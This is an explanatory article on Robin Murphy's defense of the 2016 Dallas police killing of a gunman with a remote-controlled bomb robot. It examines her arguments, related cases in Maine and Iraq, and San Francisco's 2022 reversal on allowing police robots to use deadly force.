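# Robin Murphy on police use of armed robots

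## Robin Murphy and the Dallas killing of July 2016

Robin Murphy is an American computer scientist, a professor emeritus at Texas A&M University and a founder of rescue robotics, the use of robots in disasters to search for survivors and gather information for the people running the response. In July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to kill Micah Johnson, a gunman who had shot dead five officers. It was apparently the first time US police had killed anyone with a robot. Murphy defended the police. The question of arming police robots came up again in 2022, when San Francisco debated a written policy that would have allowed it.

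### Murphy's work in disasters

Murphy trained as a mechanical engineer at Georgia Tech, worked in process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks at industrial plants) and then returned to Georgia Tech for a doctorate in computer science, which she finished in 1992. In an interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2016), she dated her interest in disasters to 1995, the year of the Kobe earthquake in Japan and the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Both left collapsed structures that rescuers could enter only at great risk, and Murphy thought robots and artificial intelligence could help.

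In September 2001 she took part in the response at the World Trade Center, which people in the field generally regard as the first use of robots in the emergency phase of a disaster. From 2002 to 2018 she directed the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, a group that helps responders use ground, aerial and marine robots. Her later deployments included Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 and Hurricane Harvey in 2017. By February 2016, five months before the Dallas killing, she and her team had worked at more than 18 disasters or incidents and in more than 35 exercises.

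Murphy concluded from this experience that a disaster, like an emergency room, is "not the place to try new or experimental systems", as she told ACM. Her team took only robots that it had tried in a realistic mock-up and whose performance under extreme conditions it already knew. It did so because a robot that breaks down in the wrong spot can block the only way in, as one did at the Pike River Mine disaster, and halt the rescue.

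She also knew military robotics. Murphy belonged to the Defense Science Study Group in 1997 and 1998, and later served on the Defense Science Board and the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, which advise the Pentagon and the Air Force on technology. Her publications include the Defense Science Board's 2012 report on the role of autonomy in military systems. Her field studies led David Woods, who researches how people and machines work together, to propose what he called "(Robin) Murphy's Law" of autonomy: robots in the field will be less autonomous than their planners intended, leaving people without good ways to coordinate with them.

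### How a bomb-disposal robot works

A bomb-disposal robot is a tracked or wheeled machine with cameras and an arm. An officer drives it from a distance to inspect or disarm explosives. The one used in Dallas was a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, made by a subsidiary of the defense company Northrop Grumman. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) describes it as about the size of a lawnmower, with heavy treaded wheels and a large extendable arm. The arm can lift 60 to 145 pounds, depending on how far it is extended, according to *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016), a briefing for the US Congress.

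The operator stays behind cover, outside the range of a possible blast, and watches video from the robot's cameras. They use hand controls to drive and turn the robot, swing its arm, and open or close its gripper. The commands travel by radio or cable. The operator would typically drive the robot up to a suspicious package, look at it from several angles, perhaps X-ray it, and then either carry it away or break it apart with a disruptor, which fires a jet of water. The operator knows only what the cameras and other sensors pick up, and so can miss something in a dark room or an awkward corner that an officer on the spot would notice.

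Police also use these robots to look inside buildings, to help in negotiations with hostage-takers and to deliver tear gas. Popular Science's *Police Used Bomb Disposal Robot To Kill A Dallas Shooting Suspect* points out that bomb squads often fit them with small charges to set off a suspected bomb where it lies. Using the explosives against a person was new in Dallas. The robots were common by then. James cites a report that the Defense Department had passed 479 of them to police agencies between 2006 and 2014.

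In this kind of control, called teleoperation, a person at a distance sees through the robot's sensors and commands its actions. NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026) describes a recent example from Sacramento County, California, where a man with a knife had barricaded himself in a garage. A deputy, Tom Lee, flew a drone with a magnet taped to it to within inches of the man and lifted the knife out of his hand.

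Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose some of its own actions without a person commanding each one, as when a warehouse robot finds its own way between shelves. A robot can be autonomous in some functions but not others, so it might steer itself around obstacles while a person keeps sole control of any weapon. The Dallas robot needed a person to direct its movements, as Fortune (2016) noted the day after the attack, and officers made the decision to kill.

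### The attack and the standoff

On the evening of July 7, 2016, about 800 people marched through downtown Dallas to protest against the police killings of two Black men, Alton Sterling in Louisiana and Philando Castile in Minnesota. About 100 officers were on duty for the march. Shortly before 9 p.m., Johnson, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran who had served in Afghanistan, parked beside El Centro College, a community college, and began shooting at the officers. He killed three in the first burst of gunfire and a transit officer a little way up the street. He shot his way into the college, climbed to the second floor and killed a fifth officer from a window. Nine other officers and two civilians were hurt. Early reports, including James's briefing, put the number of wounded officers at seven.

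Police cornered Johnson on the second floor, at the far end of a hallway. Investigators later collected about 200 shell casings, 118 of them from that hallway, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. Johnson said he would speak only to a Black officer. Larry Gordon, a Black negotiator with the department's special weapons and tactics (SWAT) team, talked with him from about 30 feet away. The police chief, David Brown, said they talked for about two hours, but Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*, which draws on Gordon's recollections ten years later, gives four hours.

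Brown gave his fullest early account three days after the attack, in CNN's *Interview With Dallas Police Chief David Brown* (2016). He said Johnson laughed and sang, asked how many officers he had hit, said he wanted to kill more and claimed to have planted bombs. Johnson was behind a brick corner, out of officers' sight, and a sniper could get a clear shot only if officers exposed themselves to his fire. Brown came to believe that Johnson might charge at any moment and kill several officers before they could stop him. On his way out to a press conference, Brown told the team to have a plan to end the standoff by the time he got back.

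Officers recalled in later interviews that the team had considered firing a heavy rifle through the walls, but the walls were thin and there might still be students in the building. They had also considered climbing down the outside or breaking in through the ceiling, but judged both too dangerous for whoever had to go. They proposed to Brown that they use the robot with an explosive charge on its arm. Brown told reporters that the team had improvised the idea in 15 or 20 minutes (DW, *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb*, 2016). He said his only guidance was to ask how much explosive they meant to use and to tell them not to bring the building down.

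Brown approved the plan. At about 2:30 a.m. on July 8, roughly five and a half hours after the first shots, officers drove the robot to a wall close to Johnson and set off the charge, which killed him. The blast damaged the robot's arm, but the robot still worked. Two students had hidden in the college all night, too frightened to leave, and police brought them out later that morning.

The department had owned the robot for eight years, but the plan to use it this way was only about 15 minutes old. Murphy's rule for rescue work would have allowed the robot but not this untested use of it. However, a rescue team can usually decide to keep an untested robot out, and Brown thought that waiting would itself lead to deaths.

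Brown consistently gave officer safety as his reason. On the morning of July 8, he said that police "saw no other option" and that the alternatives would have put officers in great danger. When a reporter asked about the decision again on July 11, Brown replied, "This wasn't an ethical dilemma, for me," and added that he would use any tool necessary to save his officers' lives, according to the CNN transcript *Dallas Police Chief Holds a News Conference* (2016). He said less about alternatives that might have spared Johnson. When the CNN interviewer asked whether police could have used riot gas, Brown did not explain why they had not, but said he gave little weight to critics who had not been there.

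Two details in the early coverage were wrong, and one of them still circulates. Reporters who had seen pictures of the department's robots guessed that it had used an Andros F6, but at a press conference on July 11 the police identified the robot as another Andros model, the Mark V-A1. Early reports also placed the killing in a parking garage. Brown said at the same press conference that Johnson died on the second floor of the college (KERA News, *Five Updates On The Dallas Shooting From Police Chief David Brown*, 2016). Chappell (2016) had already placed the standoff there on July 8, but a 2018 KERA story again placed it in a garage. The location affects any judgment of the risk, because an explosion is more dangerous in a college building with thin interior walls and students in hiding than in an empty garage.

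### The grand jury and the police file

A grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether the evidence justifies a criminal charge, examines every police shooting in Dallas County. Prosecutors took the Johnson case to a grand jury more than a year after the attack. On January 31, 2018, District Attorney Faith Johnson, no relation to the gunman, announced that the grand jury had returned a "no bill", declining to charge the officers.

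The no bill settled little beyond the criminal question. A grand jury does not explain a no bill, and it has no duty to consider whether a different tactic would have worked or whether a department should plan to use this one again. The public could check little for itself at the time, because officials had refused requests from the Associated Press and other outlets for the autopsy, the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiation while the investigation was still open. Brown had by then written about the decision in his autobiography, but he said he had deliberately not looked at the investigative file.

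The Dallas television station WFAA asked for the whole file in October 2018. The police and the city resisted, but the Texas attorney general sided with the station, and in 2021 the department released thousands of photographs and dozens of hours of video. The video shows officers trying for several hours to talk Johnson out, and one of them worrying that his bullets were passing easily through the walls. This supports Brown's claim that the officers in the hallway were in danger as long as the standoff lasted.

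### Precedents, and the case in Maine

Experts looked for an earlier police killing by robot and found none. The Texas Tribune quoted Willard Oliver, a criminal justice professor and former police officer, who called the tactic "shocking" and "very innovative". Robot makers told The Intercept they knew of no case in which anyone had turned one of their machines into a lethal weapon.

The nearest precedent was in Iraq in the mid-2000s, when US soldiers taped an anti-personnel mine to a small robot and drove it down an alley to kill an insurgent. That too was improvised, and the military writer Peter Singer, who has often described the episode, told The Intercept that the practice was not established military doctrine. Police had used robots against people before, but with other tools. In 1993 officers in Prince George's County, Maryland, used a robot's water cannon to disarm a man hiding in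 a closet. In 2011 police in Tennessee sent a robot carrying tear gas into a house and accidentally started a fire.

DT Next's *Empathy in technology*, a reprint of a 2020 New York Times article, says that police in Dixmont, Maine, ended a 2018 shootout "in a similar manner" to the Dallas killing. The two cases are only partly alike. According to Bangor Daily News (2018), which drew on police reports, 61-year-old Michael Grendell had shut himself in his house and was firing at the state police outside. He seemed to be in a mental health crisis. Officers could not tell where in the house the shots were coming from, and they decided to have a robot bring an explosive charge to the house and knock down a wall so they could see him.

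Grendell shot the robot as it reached a window. The police set off the charge anyway, and the whole house collapsed. Grendell climbed out of the wreckage and picked up a rifle, and officers shot him in the face and torso when he did not put it down. He survived, and his lawsuit settled for $400,000, the most that Maine law allows in a claim against the state, as Bangor Daily News (2022) reported.

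Dixmont was a second case of US police setting off a robot's explosive beside a person they were trying to arrest, but not a second killing by robot. Grendell's lawyer argued that Grendell survived only because he shot the robot and stopped it from coming closer. According to the police reports, the charge was meant to open a wall, but it brought down the house, which suggests that police cannot reliably predict the effect of such a charge.

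Carpenter (2023), in *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing*, called Dallas the only known case of US local police killing a suspect with a robot under an officer's control. That still appears to be true at the end of 2026. Carpenter notes that no federal agency counts such killings. The claim therefore rests on press coverage, though a second one would be hard to keep out of the news.

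## Murphy's defense of the Dallas police, claim by claim

In *Rescue Robotics*, a short interview for the Texas A&M Foundation, White (2016) asked Murphy what she thought of the robot that Dallas police had used. Murphy answered in seven sentences and made four claims: the robot was a tool like any other that police use; it took the place of an officer who would otherwise have delivered the explosive; the police who operate such robots have trained for decades, and it is insulting to second-guess them; and it can be unethical not to use robots when public safety is at risk. This is her only known statement about Dallas from 2016. The interview left her little room to argue for these claims, but other people made similar arguments at greater length that summer.

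### A tool like any other

David Klinger, a criminologist at the University of Missouri-St. Louis, made the legal version of this claim in Scientific American's *Are Robots Still Just "Tools" When They Are Used to Kill?* "The law doesn't discriminate among sorts of delivery systems for deadly force," he said. Klinger reasoned that if an officer may shoot someone, the officer may also run that person over with a car, as some have done, or use an explosive. On this view, legality depends only on whether the threat justified lethal force.

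Scherer (2016) applied the same reasoning to responsibility in *Op-ed*, an article for the Future of Life Institute. A person controlled every significant movement of the Dallas robot, so legal liability falls where it would have if the operator had placed the bomb by hand.

Officers in the college argued this way too. Thompson's book *Standoff* (2020), which reconstructs the night largely from the officers' side, describes how Jeremy Borchardt, a SWAT officer who specialized in explosive entry, proposed using the robot to his sergeant, Josh Hertel. The department's general orders allowed officers to use any available weapon once lethal force was justified, so an officer who had lost his pistol could kill with a rock. Borchardt did not see how a bomb was different.

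Ryan Calo, a law professor who studies robotics, disagreed with part of this. In *Focus on Human Decisions, Not Technological Ethics of Police Robots*, he pointed out that a police killing with a knife would not have started a national conversation. He argued that robots raise ethical questions because they let police do things they could not do before. But he also wanted people to look past the technology to the human decision, above all to whether it was legitimate to kill Johnson rather than incapacitate him, since a robot could do either. Calo's view of who is responsible is therefore fairly close to Murphy's, but he disagrees with her that robots are ordinary.

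The philosopher Patrick Lin thought the method of killing could matter even when lethal force is justified. In *Should the Police Have Robot Suicide-Bombers?*, he asked readers to imagine that the robot had thrown acid at Johnson or used a flamethrower. Anyone who objects to that accepts that some methods are worse than others. Lin added that American police have very rarely used bombs against suspects.

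Lin's examples count against the explosive more than the robot. The worry would have been the same if an officer had thrown a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, around the corner by hand, and much smaller if the robot had fired one bullet. Matt Barnett, an explosives expert who demonstrated a similar charge for WTVR's *How police used robot, explosives to take out Dallas sniper* (2016), explained that a blast kills with flying fragments and a pressure wave, and does more damage to a body indoors than in the open. The SWAT team normally used a few grams at a time. When Borchardt suggested a pound, Hertel at first refused, partly because the pressure wave would bounce off the floors and walls and nobody knew how much stronger it would get.

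Five days after the killing, the philosopher and Vietnam veteran Paul Woodruff (2016) considered in *Ethical Questions Must Be Asked About Use of Police Robot* whether the robot had put innocent people in danger, and answered "apparently no". That now looks too generous. According to Thompson, officers weighing their options were still unsure whether they had cleared the building of students and teachers, and two students were in fact hiding there. The blast did not hurt them, but police could not have been sure of that beforehand. Murphy's comparison with other tools therefore works well for legal responsibility, but badly for the new element, the explosive.

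Lin also worried about trust, and this worry does concern the robot. Unlike most police weapons, the robot is also used to bring food and phones to people police are negotiating with. In 2015, police in San Jose, California, sent a bomb robot with a phone and a pizza to an armed man on a freeway overpass, and eventually talked him out of suicide (WGBH, 2016). In Dallas, the negotiator, Larry Gordon, told Police1 that he kept Johnson talking with open-ended questions to buy time while his colleagues moved the robot into position. A person who has heard about Dallas may be less willing to let such a robot come near. Lin cited no later negotiation that failed for this reason, so the harm is still a guess.

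### The substitution claim

Murphy called the robot "a straight substitution". She said it was her "understanding" that without the robot an officer would have "walked in, packed the C-4 charge and backed away slowly," but she did not say who had told her this.

If she was right, the robot is easy to defend. Without it, the same charge would have killed Johnson in the same place, but an officer would have had to stand near him. Anyone who objected to the robot would be asking an officer to risk death for no benefit to Johnson.

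But if the police would otherwise have waited, Johnson might have surrendered, become too weak to fight, or charged down the hallway and killed more officers. In that case, using the robot may have determined whether he lived. It raised his chance of dying by roughly the chance he had of surviving without it. That would be ten percentage points if he had a 90% chance of dying in the standoff anyway, and fifty if the odds were even. Murphy's version implies an increase near zero.

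Thompson's account gives good reason to doubt that version. Besides the heavy rifles and the approaches from above, the team considered bringing down the ceiling with explosives, but that would have taken a giant bomb. They also considered driving a robot with a shotgun down the hallway, but Johnson could probably have disabled it before it fired. The idea closest to Murphy's was to attach a charge to a wall beside Johnson, either to collapse it on him or to open a hole for a sniper. Borchardt tried to pry open a locked door nearby, but stopped when Johnson heard it and shouted. Borchardt thought that "sending any officer down that hallway was sending him to his death".

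Murphy's description fits door breaching much better. Police breaking into a building often fix small explosive charges to its doors by hand. For a couple of months before the attack, the Dallas team had been using a borrowed robot to place such charges, because that was often safer than sending an officer to the doorway. In that work, the robot did replace an officer who would have done the same job. Murphy may have had this practice in mind, but the team had not been sending officers to set charges beside armed men.

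Police Chief David Brown's explanation also fits badly with Murphy's. When he said that the alternatives would have put officers in grave danger, he was explaining why officers would not take those risks. According to the Dallas Observer's *Chief Brown, on CNN, Describes Choice to Use Robot to End Standoff*, the alternative he described was a sniper's shot, not an explosive charge carried in by an officer.

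A weaker claim, that the police would have killed Johnson some other way, is more plausible. Gordon thought Johnson had come to die. When Gordon offered to let him tell his story to television crews, Johnson replied, "I've said enough with this rifle." Police1 reported in 2026 that the police had considered waiting him out but decided that this was also too dangerous.

Still, waiting had some chance of working. By about 10 p.m. the team had Johnson at least partly contained, and it dealt with barricaded people nearly every week. Officers had put up bulletproof panels and placed a robot in the hallway so they could watch its video from farther back. Johnson was also bleeding, and had written on a wall in his own blood, according to Police Magazine's *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (2016). Much of what is known about the alternatives comes from officers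 who took part and had reason to remember them as hopeless. Columbia Journalism Review noted that Thompson also used photographs, public documents and archival audio, which helps, but no document can show what Johnson would have done by morning. He would probably have died that night even without the robot, but that is a much weaker claim than "a straight substitution".

### Whether safer force means more force

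The robot may also have affected the decision itself. Brown rejected the other options because of the danger to officers, and the robot removed that danger. If police turn down some attacks only because officers might die, a weapon that protects officers will lead them to carry out some of those attacks.

Scherer took this argument from the debate over military drones. Commanders think hard before sending pilots into a combat zone, and presumably hesitate less before sending a drone. He thought using the robot was fairly reasonable in Dallas, where the danger was exceptional, but feared that police would be tempted to use robots this way in less exceptional cases. Peter Asaro, who studies the ethics of military robots at The New School, also predicted in Stanford CIS's *When Police Use Robots to Kill People* that once the tactic is standard practice, police will use it in cases less clear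 than Dallas.

A writer at Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, looked for support in psychology. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone kills one other person to stop it. In experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene, 31% of people said they would push a man off a bridge to save the five, 59% said they would do it by flipping a switch, and 63% said they would do it with a switch from farther away. The writer concluded that people accept killing more readily at a distance, so an officer under stress might turn to a robot and use more force than the situation called for.

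These figures show little about robots. Nearly all of the increase came with the switch, and distance added only four points. An officer with a rifle already kills by pulling a trigger, so on this evidence, moving from a rifle to a robot should make little difference. The experiments also left out personal danger, as a reader pointed out below the post. An officer facing a gunman may shoot first out of fear, a reason that an operator behind cover doesn't have. Scherer granted this and suggested that fear may explain why an officer shot Philando Castile, one of the two men whose deaths the Dallas marchers were protesting.

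So distance should make a frightened officer less likely to shoot, but it could make a commander more likely to order an attack, because the commander no longer has to send anyone into danger. In Dallas the decision was a commander's, so the worry is reasonable there.

Events since Dallas partly support both sides. As far as anyone knows, police have not killed anyone else with a robot in the ten years after Dallas, which counts against a quick slide into routine use. But Asaro warned about what would follow once the tactic became standard, and it never did. The 2018 case in Dixmont, Maine, is more troubling because police there used a robot to deliver an explosive in a much less clear situation than the one in Dallas.

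### Second-guessing trained operators

Murphy was right that the operators had experience. Bomb squads had used robots for decades by 2016. Good Morning America reported that police typically train for two full weeks at first and then continue training within their departments. It also quoted a source at the ATF, the federal explosives agency, who said that police had practiced killing a suspect with a robot but had never done it in the field. Borchardt, who drove the robot, had carried out more forced entries than anyone else in the Dallas SWAT team's history. The team had also set off a pound of explosives indoors in training, but only where it could retreat safely.

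All of this bears much more on whether the officers could get the robot to Johnson and set off the charge without killing themselves than on whether they should have killed him. Brown made that decision, so a critic can admire how Borchardt handled the robot and still think Brown should have waited.

The police themselves second-guessed the plan. Hertel asked what would happen if the device failed and Johnson escaped. After agreeing to the plan, he told the team to call an outside explosives expert about the size of the charge and how far to pull back. New York's police commissioner, Bill Bratton, commented on the decision in terms that are hard to see as an insult. He did not directly criticize it, but said that it "deserves to be reviewed" and that there should be a public discussion before police used such tactics regularly (McGurty, 2016, *Dallas police chief defends use of robot to kill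 gunman*).

Murphy had herself set a demanding standard seven years earlier, when she and David Woods proposed replacements for Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics in *Beyond Asimov* (2009). Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Murphy and Woods objected that this makes the robot responsible for safety, when responsibility belongs to the people who design, buy and operate it. They wrote that meeting the legal minimum "is not enough", and their own first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and its users together meet "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics".

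The paper recommends formal safety plans, emergency checklists, and aircraft-style recorders so that investigators can find out what a robot was doing when something went wrong. It also suggests that developers test their work by asking what a group of experts would write, after an accident, about the robot's safety and the developers' professionalism. More generally, it argues that decision-makers should expect to have to explain their decisions.

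They also acknowledged the limits of operators, using bomb-squad robots as an example. The operator works through a screen, with a time delay and often a poor interface, and may be tired, overloaded or under great stress. When something unexpected happens, the operator may not respond well in time. Calo mentions a related mistake from the month before Dallas, when police in Orlando sent a bomb robot into the Pulse nightclub. Officials came to believe that the gunman had strapped explosives to some of his victims, because a photo showed a battery part next to a body. The part had fallen out of an exit sign or smoke detector.

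Murphy and Woods might still have allowed the Dallas killing. They called Asimov's ban on harming people an anachronism, because armies had already armed robots, and they wrote mostly about design and accidents. The police also had no professional standard to meet for killing someone with a bomb robot. Hertel's questions and the call to the expert were the sort of precaution the paper recommends, taken in a very short time. But a rule that tells people to prepare for expert review invites second-guessing. Murphy's two positions are consistent only if she meant to dismiss uninformed criticism and not review by people who know the work, which she may well have meant but did not say.

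Two other roboticists, Williams and Haring (2023), later made a much broader challenge in *No Justice, No Robots*, arguing that roboticists should refuse to work with American police at all. They start by defining trust as making yourself vulnerable to someone because you have good reason to believe that they have suitable dispositions, meaning roughly the right aims and habits. A roboticist who helps a police department risks that someone there will misuse the robot, lends the police respectability, and may discourage students whose communities police have mistreated from joining the field.

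Williams and Haring apply this even to bomb disposal. They imagine a roboticist, Rita, who is considering building such a robot with a police lieutenant, Anton. Rita needs to trust Anton, his department, and the institution of American policing, whose origins they trace partly to slave patrols and the violent suppression of workers. They conclude that she cannot, however decent Anton may be, and that projects like this should wait until some other institution can take them on.

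This argument exposes a weakness in Murphy's answer, because decades of training are evidence of competence but little evidence of dispositions. But the argument has weaknesses too. It would leave police to handle bombs with fewer or worse robots until a new institution existed, and people could die in the meantime. Williams and Haring also count the Maine case among those in which police strapped explosives to robots to kill suspects, although according to police reports the charge was meant to open a wall. And an argument about policing as a whole cannot show that Brown chose wrongly in Dallas. It does undercut the idea that the public should defer to police because they are well trained.

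### A duty to use robots

Murphy ended by saying that it can be "unethical not to use robots when public safety is at risk." Her rescue work shows why she would think so. In the same interview she described EMILY, a floating lifeguard robot that helped bring more than 250 Syrian refugees to shore in its first two weeks with Greek rescuers. Anyone who sends a person to do a dangerous job that a robot could do as well needs a good reason.

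The principle can also apply to police work. *Policing Police Robots*, a law review essay by Elizabeth Joh, suggests that robots could make arrests and searches safer for both officers and suspects. Mic's *Police Robots Could Save Black Lives and Blue Lives* makes a similar case for unarmed robots that would let an officer talk to someone from a distance, without the fear that can lead to a hasty shot.

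Murphy's principle does not by itself justify arming police robots, because it is about who should face the danger once a job needs doing, not which jobs need doing. Finding survivors is obviously good, but someone must first show that a killing is necessary, and a robot's ability to do it safely doesn't help show that. If Brown was right that Johnson would soon kill more officers, the principle favors sending the robot over a person. Otherwise, it gives no reason to send an armed robot.

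The principle can even favor less force. Trying to capture a gunman may get an officer killed, but a failed attempt by a robot may destroy only the robot, so it is more reasonable to try something nonlethal first. Asaro asked in the Center for Internet and Society's *DALLAS* (2016) why the police, if they could set off a bomb, could not have set off a tear gas canister on the robot instead. The manufacturer offered a mount for dispensing gas, according to WTVR, though it was not known whether Dallas had one. Police robots also commonly carried flashbangs, which stun people with light and noise.

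The team did consider tear gas but, according to Thompson, decided against it for several reasons. Many officers had rushed to the college without their gas masks, and Johnson might have brought one. Borchardt also thought that if the gas drove Johnson out, he would come out shooting.

Tear gas from a robot has worked against an armed man in Lubbock, Texas. TheBlaze reported that a man in a hotel room shot at a bomb-squad robot, which then sprayed gas through the broken window. He crawled out badly disoriented, the robot drove on top of him, and SWAT officers arrested him alive. Johnson was a harder case because he had military training and a rifle, he had already killed five officers, and the police were in the same building, behind thin walls. Officers could probably have fetched masks during a standoff that lasted several hours, so the lack of masks is a poor reason to have ruled gas out.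 The risk that Johnson would come out firing is a much better reason, and Asaro's question does not address it.

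## Remote control, autonomy and the San Francisco vote of 2022

The Dallas police had improvised during an emergency, relying on a general order that covered any weapon. Six years later, San Francisco considered a rule written specifically for robots. It would have been a standing authorization, a policy that permits a use of force in advance.

### The policy and the votes

San Francisco took up the question because of Assembly Bill 481, a state law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2021. It bars California police from using military-style equipment, including armored vehicles, tear gas and remotely piloted robots, unless their local governing body has approved a written policy for it. Police must also report every year on how they used the equipment. Mission Local reported that San Francisco's department had 17 robots, 12 of them working, and had never used one to attack anyone.

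The department's first draft did not address whether officers could use force with a robot. Aaron Peskin, a member of the Board of Supervisors (the city's legislature), proposed adding "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." The police replaced this with a sentence allowing robots to be used for deadly force when a risk to life was imminent and would "outweigh any other force option available". The wording was muddled, because a risk cannot outweigh an option. Peskin accepted it, saying the department had made the case that lethal force might sometimes be the only option.

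On November 29, 2022, the board replaced the muddled phrase with a requirement that officers first try other kinds of force and de-escalation, or evaluate them and conclude that they would not work. Only the police chief and two other senior officials could give permission. The board then approved the policy 8–3, with Dean Preston, Hillary Ronen and Shamann Walton voting against it, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022).

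Protests followed, and on December 6 the board reversed itself. Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) reported a unanimous vote for a ban, while ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* gives the vote as 8–3. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for that day show several votes, which explains the difference. A first motion passed 6–5, but as recorded it only struck out the restrictions from the week before, which would apparently have left the original permission in place, and the board unanimously rescinded it. The board then voted 8–3 to add the ban, worded as "robots will not be used as a deadly force option", with Matt Dorsey, Rafael Mandelman and Catherine Stefani opposed. Finally, it voted 11–0 to pass the amended ordinance, which covered the whole equipment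 policy.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors gave the ordinance final approval a week later, 10–1. It had also sent a separate copy of the robot provisions back to committee for more discussion, so Crowe (2022), in *In reversal, San Francisco bans police from using robots with lethal force*, called the ban temporary. But the ban has lasted, and the same sentence remains in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*. In June 2026 the supervisors unanimously authorized continued use of the equipment (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy*, 2026).

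### From one emergency to a standing rule

Murphy does not appear to have commented publicly on the San Francisco debate, so readers can only infer her view from her other work.

Some of Murphy's work favors planning ahead. She took only tested robots to disasters, and she co-chaired the study behind the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), which found that the armed forces had rushed robots into war without enough training or settled ideas about how to use them. The study also praised troops for using robots in ways that engineers had not foreseen, so Murphy probably did not oppose all improvisation. Still, a department that expects to use an explosive robot would do better to work out the size of the charge beforehand than to call an expert during a standoff, as the Dallas team did.

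Having no rule is also risky. In Fortune (2022), John Lindsay-Poland of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization that was monitoring the new law, said that many California policies were vague about armed robots and that some departments might assume they were allowed to use them. San Francisco's first draft would have been vague too. A written proposal at least lets the public object before police use a robot to kill someone.

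But Murphy's defense of Dallas does not justify the rule that San Francisco proposed. She was defending a decision about one gunman in one standoff, while a rule also has to work for people unknown to those who wrote it. The November wording let officers skip the alternatives if they evaluated them and concluded they would fail, which is the judgment people dispute in the Dallas case. Limiting who could give permission added little protection. The ACLU's article calls this a "perfunctory check", and in Dallas the chief himself approved the plan after asking very little about it.

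The San Francisco police also had in mind a rather different use of robots from the one in Dallas. The department said in its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that it had no plans to put guns on robots. A robot might instead carry an explosive charge to breach a building and "incapacitate or disorient" a violent person inside. The department classed such a charge as intermediate force, or as a higher category if it caused serious injury or death. But officers have to choose the charge before they know what it will do, and in Dixmont, Maine, police who meant only to open a wall caused a house to collapse.

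Even rare mistakes would matter under a standing rule. The Dallas SWAT team dealt with barricaded people nearly every week, or roughly 500 times in ten years. If a rule led such a team to kill one person needlessly in every 500 standoffs, that would be one death each decade, and most cities will not have an emergency like the one in Dallas in that time. In such an emergency, the robot might save several officers, so the rule could still be worth having. But the Dallas case is no basis for estimating how often police would make these mistakes.

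The police chief, William Scott, argued that the department needed the option because mass violence was becoming more common. According to the ACLU's article, the police cited the 2017 massacre in Las Vegas. This was a weak example because the gunman fired for about ten minutes from a hotel room on the 32nd floor, and the Dallas team took longer than that to come up with its plan. A robot is mainly useful in a long standoff, when police also have the most time to try something else.

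Under the ban, San Francisco officers facing an attack like the one in Dallas would have to break the rule, wait, or expose themselves to gunfire. Even so, one can consistently think that Brown was right and that San Francisco was right to reject the authorization. The ban rules out a robot attack in the rare case that resembles Dallas, while the authorization would have been available in every standoff.

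### What remote control settles

A protester's sign outside City Hall, pictured in Stanley's *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots* (2022), read "We all saw that movie". Films about killer robots are usually about machines that decide for themselves, which San Francisco was not proposing to use. The word "robot" can obscure this difference because it also covers remote-controlled machines. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) gives a common definition of a robot as a mechanical object that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world, and it includes remote-controlled drones in that definition.

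In *San Francisco Considers Allowing Law Enforcement Robots to Use Lethal Force* (Shapiro and Scott, 2022), Paul Scharre, who helped create US policy on autonomous weapons, said that people still control the robots police use. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, made the same distinction in the University of Virginia's *Killer Robots Have Been Approved to Fight Crime*. She found it hard to imagine that American police would, or legally could, use robots that decide on their own when to use force.

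The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes arming police robots whether or not a person controls them. Crowe reported that EFF analyst Matthew Guariglia welcomed the San Francisco ban as a vote against deadly force "with remote-controlled robots". EFF acknowledged that no one had yet seen an autonomous armed robot in American policing, but warned that tools used in war are often later used at home. It cited the Kargu, an armed drone that Turkey sent to Libya in 2020 and that EFF described as fully autonomous.

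Scharre and Deeks were right about San Francisco's proposal, which was for teleoperated robots. A person chooses the target and the moment, so software cannot pick the wrong victim, and investigators know whom to question. EFF's warning is reasonable about equipment, since the Pentagon has already given police hundreds of bomb-disposal robots, but it is weaker as a prediction about autonomous killing, because police work under much stricter limits than soldiers. Scharre stressed that armies use robots to kill an enemy, while police are there to protect citizens.

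Even with a human in control, one open question is what the operator can see. The ACLU has warned that a robot's limited awareness makes officers more likely to use force "inappropriately and/or on the wrong targets", according to Mission Local. In Dallas, police were sure of their target but knew much less about who else was in the building.

How well the operator can think also matters. In a talk about robots in the field, Murphy (2019) used a 2007 mine disaster to show how the demands of seeing through a robot, doing the task and working with a team can together exceed what an operator can handle. Fatigue, worry, rusty skills and protective clothing make this worse. Borchardt drove the Dallas robot successfully in the middle of the night, but a policy should not assume that every operator will manage as well.

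Remote control also does not guarantee that the commander who authorizes an attack decides carefully. If distance makes commanders more willing to order an attack, it does so even when an officer controls every movement of the robot.

### Murphy's research on autonomy

In Murphy's 2012 study, "autonomy" meant automating a particular function within programmed limits, not computers taking uncontrolled action, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. The study recommended that the military use more of it, especially for automatic landing, path planning and returning to base after losing contact.

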